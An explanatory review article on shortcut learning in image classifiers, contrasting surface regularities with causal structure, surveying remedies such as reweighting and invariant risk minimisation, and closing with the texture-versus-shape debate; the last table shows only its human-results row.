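# Do deep neural networks learn surface regularities or explanatory structure, and can they explain their classifications?

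## What the question asks

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. It learns its settings from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network used as a classifier takes a photograph, an X-ray or a defendant's record and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as cow or camel, tumour or no tumour, high risk or low risk. These classifiers are often very accurate, but their accuracy does not show how they arrive at their answers. A network may have learned what makes a label correct, or it may have learned something that usually accompanies the label, such as the pasture in photographs of cows. People who use these labels or are affected by them may also want a reason for a particular one, and it is not obvious that anyone can extract a reason from a network.

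### The classifier and its training

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the example of a cat detector, for which an image 28 pixels wide and 28 high becomes a list of 784 numbers. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and puts the results through a fixed function with a bend in it. In symbols, layer $j$ computes

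$$x_j = \sigma_j(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j)$$

where $x_{j-1}$ is the incoming list, $W_j$ a table of weights, $b_j$ a list of constants and $\sigma_j$ the bent function. The most common choice of $\sigma_j$ turns every negative number into zero and leaves the others alone. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A first layer that forms 100 weighted sums of 784 pixels already has 78,500 of them, and large networks have billions. The last layer produces one score for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

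Training sets the parameters. They start out random, so the first scores are useless. Engineers run labelled examples through the network and compute the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. They then calculate, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this many thousands of times.

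Together, the layers form one function from pictures to scores, and training fits that function to the examples as a statistician fits a line to points on a graph. Freeborn explains that, with the bent function described above, the result is a surface of flat patches joined at their edges, and training adjusts how the patches lie. Nothing in the procedure refers to cats or cows. The loss measures only the gap between scores and labels, so any parameters that close the gap are equally good by that measure. A fitted function need not be superficial, since the laws of physics are also functions that fit data, but a good fit does not guarantee anything deeper.

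### What a held-out test can and cannot tell

Engineers normally measure a classifier's accuracy on a random part of the labelled data that they set aside before training. This held-out test catches a network that has merely memorised its examples. But the held-out pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same coincidences.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures of cows and camels to illustrate the problem. Suppose that nine in ten of the cows in a collection stand on grass and nine in ten of the camels stand on sand. If the pictures are split at random into training and held-out sets, the rule "green means cow, beige means camel" is right for about 90% of each set. The green background is a surface regularity, a statistical pattern that helps to predict the label but doesn't make it correct. The animal's body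 belongs to the explanatory structure, which consists of the variables and dependencies that produce the data and continue to hold when circumstances change. A network could score highly on the held-out pictures by learning either one.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules fitted the data: go by shape, count white pixels, or go by position. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers placed stars and moons elsewhere in the frame, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position. People would call shape the right answer, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape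 over position.

A distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, exposed the rule. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for cows on a beach, "cow" was not among its top five labels. They then measured the effect with wildlife cameras fixed at 20 places in the American Southwest. A network trained on pictures from some of the cameras misidentified the animal in 19.06% of new pictures from those cameras and 41.04% of pictures from the other cameras. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so the change of place is the more likely cause.

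Only some shifts are informative in this way. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) adopts a distinction between diversity shift, where inputs come from a region that the training data never covered, and correlation shift, where a spurious correlation (a link between cue and label that need not hold elsewhere) changes or reverses. An unfamiliar breed of cow in a green meadow is a diversity shift, and the rule "green means cow" still classifies it correctly. The rule fails when cows appear on sand, which is a correlation shift. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues identified when a shift can reveal reliance on spurious cues, and concluded that most leading benchmarks probably contain no such shift. On those benchmarks, the models with the best ordinary accuracy also tend to do best on the shifted data, a pattern that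 should disappear if the shift penalised reliance on the cues.

The training procedure also does not determine which rule a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting parameters. The networks had equivalent scores on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

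### Three marks of explanatory structure

It would be hard to tell by inspection whether a rule is deep or shallow, so the definition of explanatory structure needs testable criteria. Three such criteria recur in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), where they distinguish causal models, which represent what produces the data, from statistical models, which represent only associations in the data.

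One mark of explanatory structure is stability, which the example of the cow on the beach introduced. A rule with explanatory structure keeps working when circumstances change, because what it depends on stays the same. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that grass is incidental. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that engineers usually pool and shuffle such data, which removes this evidence.

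Another mark is transfer to new questions about the same system. Someone who knows what a cow is can count the cows in a picture, say which one is lying down, or pick one out in a cartoon. The rule "green means cow" helps with none of these tasks. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, make the same point with Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between ice floes. A person who has learned the game can immediately aim for the lowest possible score or try to touch every floe exactly once. The network they discuss, which other researchers trained in 2015 to maximise the score, would have needed retraining for each new goal. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that a causal model should do better because, if its parts correspond to separate mechanisms in the world, most of them carry over to the new task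 and only a few need adapting.

The most demanding mark of explanatory structure is that a model can predict what would happen if someone intervened. The number of storks in a European country is a reasonable predictor of its birth rate, but bringing in more storks would not raise the birth rate. The cow picture would still show a cow if an editor replaced the grass with sand, but not if the editor removed the animal and kept the grass. *FADO* (2026) applies the same distinction to tables of data, separating whether a feature helps to predict an outcome from how the outcome would change, on average, if someone altered the feature.

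A small calculation from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how stability and intervention hang together, and why a surface regularity can be the better predictor until something changes. Let a cause $X_1$ vary at random with variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus random noise, also with variance $\sigma^2$. A by-product $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise with variance 1. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ with a weighted sum, and the weights that minimise the squared error are

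$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2 .$$

When $\sigma^2$ is 10, the best rule gives the by-product $X_2$ a weight of about 0.91 and the cause $X_1$ about 0.09. Its average squared error is about 0.9, against 10 for a rule that uses the cause alone, so it will do better on any held-out test from that setting. When $\sigma^2$ is 20, the best weights change to about 0.95 and 0.05. This change is the warning sign, because the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ keeps the same weights in every setting. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million by hand, the outcome does not change, since $X_2$ never influenced it, but the rule that did better on the held-out test now predicts about 909,000. The rule that uses the cause alone has the same error as before.

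*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) formalizes this connection by proving that any agent whose decisions stay close to optimal across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of what generates its data. The size of the set matters because passing one shifted test shows little more than that a rule does not depend on the cue that the test disturbed.

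A classifier can meet each of the three marks to different degrees, and may meet them for some changes and fail them for others. Philosophers disagree about whether a system that met them would understand anything, but researchers can test for the marks without settling that question.

### Two requests in the word "explain"

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a skin lesion as malignant. The patient might ask why the lesion is malignant, which is a question about cells and what made them grow, or why the network labelled it malignant, which is a question about pixels and parameters. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that in explainable AI, the field that produces accounts of what models do, "explanation" generally means an account of the model, not of the world. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) find in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable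 Machine Learning* that researchers often conflate the two. They argue that an auditor examines a model with suspicion and checks it against known facts or legal standards, while a scientist who wants to learn about the world from a model has to be ready to trust it.

A full explanation of why a network classified a tumour as cancerous may explain nothing about the tumour itself. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged to be cancerous. If the ink raised the score past the threshold, its presence fully explains the output but does not explain why the lesion would be malignant. A network that relies on the ink can also pass a held-out test easily, because the ink reflects the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information that the photograph lacks. The ink would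 be absent in actual use, when the network is supposed to help doctors decide.

Conversely, a network can teach researchers something about the world without explaining its individual predictions. Freiesleben and colleagues follow an imaginary researcher who predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from real data. Her first model is a straight line that predicts a grade of 10.46 plus 0.77 for each point by which a pupil's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. She can interpret both numbers as information about pupils. She then fits a three-layer network to all the available information, and the average squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. Individual weights now mean little, because a large weight may raise a prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. She can still learn from the network as a whole by averaging its predictions over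 pupils with the same Portuguese grade. For Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17 on the 20-point scale, she can be confident that mathematics grades depend strongly on them. Outside that range her estimate might be far off, and more data could help. What she learns about the middle range is knowledge about pupils, though only of an association, and it does not explain why the network predicted a 9 for any one pupil. Similarly, a network that had captured the real causes of cancer could leave a patient without an explanation of their own classification.

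Explaining a model and explaining the data behind it can require different versions of the same method. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of a popular method that scores how much each input feature contributes to an output. The first credits only features that the model uses, while the second spreads credit over features correlated with them. The first version gave much better guidance to simulated loan applicants who wanted to lower the risk that a model assigned to them. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the second version recovered more of the 40. A refused applicant needs to know about the bank's model, but a cancer biologist is interested in a model only as a way to find the genes.

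People judged by such a system have a stake in both questions. When a judge considers a defendant's risk score, the score deserves weight only if it depends on something that makes reoffending more likely. This matters most for a defendant who, like the cow on the beach, is unlike the training data. But a system that is sound in general can still be wrong about one person, perhaps because a clerk entered someone else's conviction. Evidence that the system is sound would not reveal that error, so a defendant who wants to contest the score has to know which entries it used. Knowing the entries would still not show that the system is sound. Confusing the two questions can also do harm. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) imagines a judge who throws out a plea agreement after reading that the most important features in a prediction were the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community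 support and criminal record. The model had predicted a low risk, but the judge took the features it had weighed as reasons to think the defendant dangerous.

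## How training comes to favour easy cues

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the surface regularity it relies on no longer holds. The network that told stars from moons by their position had learned one. Training can end in a shortcut for two reasons, which call for different remedies. In some data the surface cue is the better predictor, so even a perfect training procedure will rely on it. In other data a deeper cue predicts at least as well, but the network still relies on the surface cue because it is easier to learn.

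### When the surface cue predicts better

Standard training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training examples. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) calls this average the empirical risk:

$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1),\,y_1) + \ell(f(x_2),\,y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n),\,y_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the inputs, $y_1$ to $y_n$ their labels, $f$ the function the network computes and $\ell$ the loss on one example. For classifiers, $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 95% gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0. The loss depends only on this probability, so it is the same whether the network got the probability from the cow or from the grass.

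Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cows and camels, and a network can pick up two yes/no cues. The surface cue is the background, which agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures. The core cue is a rough outline of the animal, which agrees in 90%. Given the label, the two cues are independent, so a misleading background does not make a misleading outline any more likely. Write $s$ for the background and $c$ for the outline, each +1 for cow and −1 for camel. Bayes' rule then gives

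$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{camel})} = 2.94\,s + 2.20\,c$$

where 2.94 is $\ln(0.95/0.05)$ and 2.20 is $\ln(0.90/0.10)$. These are also the weights with the lowest average cross-entropy.

The cues agree in 86% of the pictures, and there the rule gives its answer a probability of 99.4%. In the other 14% the background has the larger weight, so the rule follows the background, with a probability of 68%. The outline therefore never changes an answer, and the rule's accuracy is 95%, the same as for the background alone. No other rule based on these two cues is more accurate. The outline still makes the probabilities more accurate. The average loss is 0.119 with both cues, 0.199 with the background alone and 0.325 with the outline alone.

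If the background is random, the rule's accuracy drops to 50%, while the outline alone would still score 90%. The rule's probabilities also become too high. It assigns its answer a probability of 99.4% when the cues agree, but is right 90% of the time, and 68% when they conflict, but is right only 10% of the time.

The optimiser correctly found the best rule for the data it had, as in the earlier calculation, where the by-product predicted the outcome better than the cause did. More pictures from the same source would only give more precise estimates of the same two weights. The error is in assuming that later pictures will resemble the training pictures.

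### How far the data narrow the choice

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested levels. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as calling any picture with a white pixel a star. Inside it are the rules that fit the training examples, some of which fail on new examples. A narrower level contains the rules that also pass a held-out test, including shortcuts. At the centre is the intended solution, which keeps working when the data shift. Training and held-out testing can narrow the choice only to the third level. Which solution is intended depends partly on what people want from the classifier.

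In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) built a case in which two rules fit the training data equally well. Each document, written in an invented language, contained short statements assigning values to things, followed by a question about a current value. The old value appeared several times and the new one only once, so "take the most recent value" and "take the rarest value" gave the same answer in every training document. They trained 75 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in 25 settings with three random seeds each, and all reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

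To find out which rule each network used, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the new value became the common one and the old value the rare one. In 13 of the 25 settings, the share of documents on which this edit moved the network towards the rare value differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In one setting the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. A researcher who trained only the first of those networks would have concluded that it didn't use rarity, while one who trained only the third would have concluded that it did. The networks are tiny and the language is artificial, but this simplicity is what allows the competing rules to satisfy the training objective exactly equally well.

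### When several cues fit

If two cues fit the data equally well, the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others, determines which one it learns. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimiser. Their stars-and-moons network had a separate weight for every pixel position, which let it use position as a shortcut. A convolutional network could not have done this, because it applies the same small detectors across the whole picture.

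The loss also favours easy cues. With cross-entropy, the size of an example's gradient with respect to the network's score is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label. If an easy cue raises that probability from 50% to 99% early in training, the gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, leaving only a fiftieth of it for learning any slower cue.

Researchers used to cite simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to arrive at simple functions, mainly as a reason why networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined its drawbacks. They joined small pictures of handwritten digits and vehicles, pairing each 0 with a car and each 1 with a truck, and trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs. All four reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles among the test pictures didn't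 change the networks' answers, but shuffling the digits left their scores unrelated to the labels. Yet one of the four architectures could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

The digits were arguably also the better cue, since they allowed 100% accuracy. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple cue the worse one. They gave small networks one simple cue that could predict the label 95% of the time and several complex cues that each predicted it perfectly. For the complex cues, the two classes alternated in seven bands along a line, so a rule had to change its answer six times. The networks scored about 95% on test data, and about 50% after the researchers scrambled the simple cue. When trained without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and scored 100%. The optimiser therefore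 failed to find a better rule that the networks could learn, unlike in the cow and camel example.

A cue can also be easy because it is strong or large. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment the core cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. The best possible classifier would make some use of both cues, so the researchers measured only how much more the networks relied on the shortcut than that classifier would. The networks did rely on it more, and the excess grew with the number of layers. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a standard network also relied too heavily on the circle when it was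 the larger shape, even if its colour was the less reliable cue. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than animals do, which may be partly why networks use them.

Hermann and colleagues also derived, with some approximations, a condition for wide networks with one hidden layer. Let $a$ be the strength with which a cue enters the input, and let its average value be $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, in units of its spread. The network relies more on the cue with the larger product $a\mu$. A cue that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, so the less reliable cue needs to be only about 1.24 times as strong for the network to rely on it more. The condition predicts which cue the network prefers, but not by how much. Networks without a nonlinear activation function show no preference for strong cues, which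 suggests that the bias depends on the nonlinearity that makes deep networks useful.

Much of this evidence comes from constructed data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that researchers had no general definition of a feature, so they built datasets in which the features were obvious. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also points out that "simple" has several distinct meanings. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks merely favour frequent patterns, and that these happen to be simple in natural data.

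The order of learning does fit the account. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), networks trained on coloured digits learned the colour early and the digit's shape only later. They relied more on colour when the pictures contained random noise, and less when trained in smaller batches (fewer examples per update). Liao and Liang's networks also began with a shortcut, copying the value at a fixed distance from the end. They later learned to look values up, so a shortcut learned early in training is not always permanent.

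### Where in the network the shortcut arises

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tried to measure how much different layers of a network contribute to its reliance on surface cues. They took four types of image network already trained on a large photo collection, split each into six blocks of consecutive layers, and trained them further on either clean data or data with an added surface cue. One cue was a handwritten digit in the corner, which matched the correct label in over 99% of the training pictures. With this cue, one network's error on clean test pictures rose from 4.3% to 25.3%.

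The researchers then trained pairs of networks in parallel so that some blocks learned from clean data and the others from the skewed data. This let them measure how much a block encoded the surface cue, making it easier for later layers to use, and how much it lost the core cue. Most of the encoding happened in shallow layers and most of the loss in deep layers, and no single block accounted for the whole shortcut.

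How early a network encodes the surface cue depends on the cue. In an image transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the surface cue was gender, the fifth block accounted for about 60% in every type of network. The loss of the core cue was more uniform, with the final layer accounting for 67% to 88% of it. Tsoy and Konstantinov defined this figure as the share of the lost accuracy that came back when only the final layer learned from clean data. Most of the information the networks needed was therefore still present just before the output. This helps explain why Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson had some success with an earlier remedy that retrains only the final layer.

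### What the remedies assume

The most direct remedy is to vary the data. In the cow and camel example, engineers could add pictures from a place with random backgrounds. Once these make up more than one ninth of the collection, the background agrees with the label in less than 90% of all pictures, and the best rule is to follow the outline whenever the cues conflict. That rule is 90% accurate in both places, which is five percentage points less than the original place had before. However, the engineers must know which cue to vary and be able to find or make the pictures.

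Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, automate the choice. Their procedure finds the regions of each training picture whose removal moves the network towards another label, covers them with neutral filling, and trains the network on the altered picture with its original label. With CLIP, a widely used image model, accuracy rose by 5.70% on the standard ImageNet photographs and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. But the procedure does not distinguish surface cues from core ones, so it may cover either a swan's neck or the lake. It makes the network rely on more cues but does not ensure that they are the right ones.

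More data of the same kind helps only in some cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network behaves as if it chose the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $D(p)$ the average number of bits per example lost to its imperfect predictions, and $N$ the number of examples. If a core rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it wins once there are more than 10,000 examples. In the cow and camel example the background is the better predictor, so no amount of data would be enough. Very large collections can even do harm, because they make it worthwhile to learn intricate signs of where a picture came from. In tests with coloured and watermarked digits, the networks moved from one cue to another in the order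 that the theory predicted.

Another remedy keeps the data and changes how much each example counts in training. Engineers group the pictures by label and surface cue, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and judge a classifier by its worst-group accuracy. Without reweighting, the best rule in the example scores 100% where the background matches the label and 0% where it does not. If both kinds of picture count equally, the background no longer predicts the label, so the best rule gives it zero weight and scores 90% in every group. Group DRO, the standard method of this type, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, and it needs a group label for every training picture. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists other methods that need group labels only for a smaller validation set, or not at all.

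*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares several methods on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Two of the methods, CVaR DRO and LfF, use no group labels. CVaR DRO concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, and LfF gives more weight to examples misclassified by a second network that is deliberately trained to rely on shortcuts. The table gives their accuracy when the background matches the type of bird in 95% or 100% of the training images.

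| Training method | Worst group, 95% match | Average, 95% match | Worst group, 100% match | Average, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.9% | 90.7% | 46.4% | 74.8% |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1% | 90.7% | 58.0% | 79.0% |
| LfF | 79.1% | 91.9% | 61.5% | 80.6% |

When 95% of the training pictures follow the pattern, the gains are considerable and average accuracy doesn't fall. At 100% there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Both methods still help, but the worst group stays far behind. The exceptions in training also have to resemble those the classifier will meet in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the composition of the minority group in a collection of celebrity faces, and the worst-group accuracy of one leading method, PDE, fell by about 34.7%.

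Training for invariance uses the differences between places directly. Engineers keep the data from each place, or environment, separate. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with their cows and camels, then looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment, as *Moment Alignment* (2025) puts the principle. In practice it adds a penalty to the loss:

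$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big)$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the network, $w$ is a multiplier on its output and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when no small rescaling of the scores would lower the loss in any environment. In the example, the rule with weights 2.94 and 2.20 has a positive penalty in the environment with random backgrounds, because it is overconfident there. A rule that gives the outline a weight of 2.20 and the background a weight of zero has no penalty in any environment.

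This works only if the surface cue varies between the environments. If cows stood on grass equally often in every place, the penalty could not single out the grass. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, cite a theoretical analysis in which the method can fail, depending on the number of environments and spurious features. *Moment Alignment* adds that a related approach, which aligns the training updates from different environments, does not guarantee a low error in a new environment. Salaudeen and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks probably contain no shift that penalises reliance on surface cues, so benchmark scores are limited evidence of whether a method reduces that reliance.

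These methods have little information to use when every training example fits both cues, as with the digits and vehicles. Yunis (2026) returned to that task in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* and restricted how training could change the weights over several rounds. In later rounds, the networks' middle layers held substantially more information about the vehicles. The approach needs no group labels or environments, but so far it has overcome spurious correlations only in simple settings. In language modelling, none of the related methods Yunis tried did better than combining several networks trained from different random starts.

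### People and animals take shortcuts too

Geirhos and colleagues accept that other learners also rely on easy cues. They tell of rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats can barely see. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. That story is a colleague's recollection, but psychologists have also documented a blocking effect, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts it. Students who memorise a chapter can do very well on a multiple-choice test but poorly on an essay.

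The objection is a good answer to anyone who takes shortcuts as proof that networks are an inferior kind of learner, but it doesn't make a high score better evidence of what a learner has learned. Psychologists responded to such cases by trusting their own tests less, and since 1903 many have followed Lloyd Morgan's rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same habit for machines. They also note that although people recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, their accuracy drops much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing.

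## Texture, shape and frequency in image classification

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the cues, such as the colour of a digit or the vehicle beside it. Ordinary photographs have no planted cues, so researchers have to find out which ones a trained network uses. They usually alter pictures in ways that leave the objects recognisable to people and measure how the network's answers change. Different alterations have led to opposite conclusions, and researchers still disagreed in 2026.

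### Filtering out frequencies

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, much as a chord is a sum of notes. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur. Most of the energy in a photograph lies in the low and middle frequencies, so one can delete many of the others and still recognise the object. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used this to make versions of a dataset that showed the same objects but had different statistics. They computed each altered picture $X'$ from the original $X$ as

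$$X' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(X) \circ M)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ converts a picture into the strengths of its frequencies, $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each frequency, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the result back into a picture. One mask kept only the low frequencies, which blurs the picture. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories, that was a little over a third of all frequencies. The other mask deleted each frequency with a probability of 10%. Jo and Bengio drew this random mask once and applied it to every picture.

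They then trained convolutional networks on one version of the pictures and tested them on all three. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Training pictures | Unfiltered test | Low-frequency test | Randomly filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
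| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

The largest gap between two tests of the same network is 28 percentage points, in the third row. Depth made little difference. A 92-layer network had the same 28-point gap in that row, and when trained on unfiltered pictures it had a gap of 20 points instead of 18. On photographs of house numbers, no gap exceeded 8 points. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface statistical regularities instead of higher-level concepts, and that they pass ordinary tests because the test pictures share those regularities. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but they doubted that this taught the networks any concepts, since another filter might open a new gap.

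The second row supports part of this conclusion. A network trained only on blurred pictures made few errors on either blurred or sharp ones, so the blurred pictures contained enough information for a rule that works on both. The network trained on sharp pictures learned a more fragile rule, but the experiment does not show which cues that rule uses. Some of the errors may also come from the strangeness of the filtered pictures rather than the loss of a cue, because deleting a tenth of the frequencies at random doubled the error rate. Jo and Bengio printed examples in which the objects are easy to recognise, but they did not measure how well people recognised them.

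Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, did identify the frequencies, and on a much larger dataset. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. For each label, they searched for a small set of frequencies, about 5% of the total, that was enough for a network to recognise the object. In the most extreme case, an 18-layer network recognised 66% of the complete pictures labelled "window screen", but 94% of the same pictures when only the chosen frequencies were left. On new photographs, and on photographs with added noise or blur, the networks were generally more accurate for labels with such frequency shortcuts than for other labels. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions, they were less accurate for those labels. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the chosen frequencies correspond to textures, which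 noisy photographs largely keep but drawings do not.

### Setting texture against shape

The best-known test of texture puts it in conflict with shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a method called style transfer to combine a photograph of an object, such as a cat, with a picture of a texture, such as elephant skin. The new picture has the layout of the photograph and the surface statistics of the texture, as measured inside a trained network. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, labelled a cat shape with grey, wrinkled skin an Indian elephant with 64% confidence.

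The researchers made 1,280 such pictures in 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four of the networks they tested could classify. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then clicked on a category. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, known as shape bias, is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

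Geirhos and colleagues traced the networks' low scores to their training pictures by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five answers included the correct label 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time on the repainted version. Ordinary photographs therefore let a network do well without learning overall shape, and training tends to favour whichever cue is easier to learn.

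The cue-conflict test shows whether a network follows shape or texture when the two disagree. They almost never disagree in real photographs, since cats have cat fur, so a network that follows texture in the test may still depend on shape in normal use. The test's score also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 labels, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%.

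### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of how Geirhos and colleagues had built the test:

- The texture pictures contained more than texture. A "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side, so it also carried colour and the shapes of small parts.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the picture contained more evidence for the texture than for the shape.
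- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object, which may have steered them towards shape.

Kim and colleagues found another possible reason for the high human score. When they asked people to name the textures in the conflict pictures, the answers agreed only weakly (0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.73 for the shapes. People may have chosen the shape partly because they could not tell what the texture was.

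To avoid these problems, Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They chose 50 pictures for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as a paw or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any picture, for 200 milliseconds, and answered by clicking on words instead of icons.

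The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with text.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
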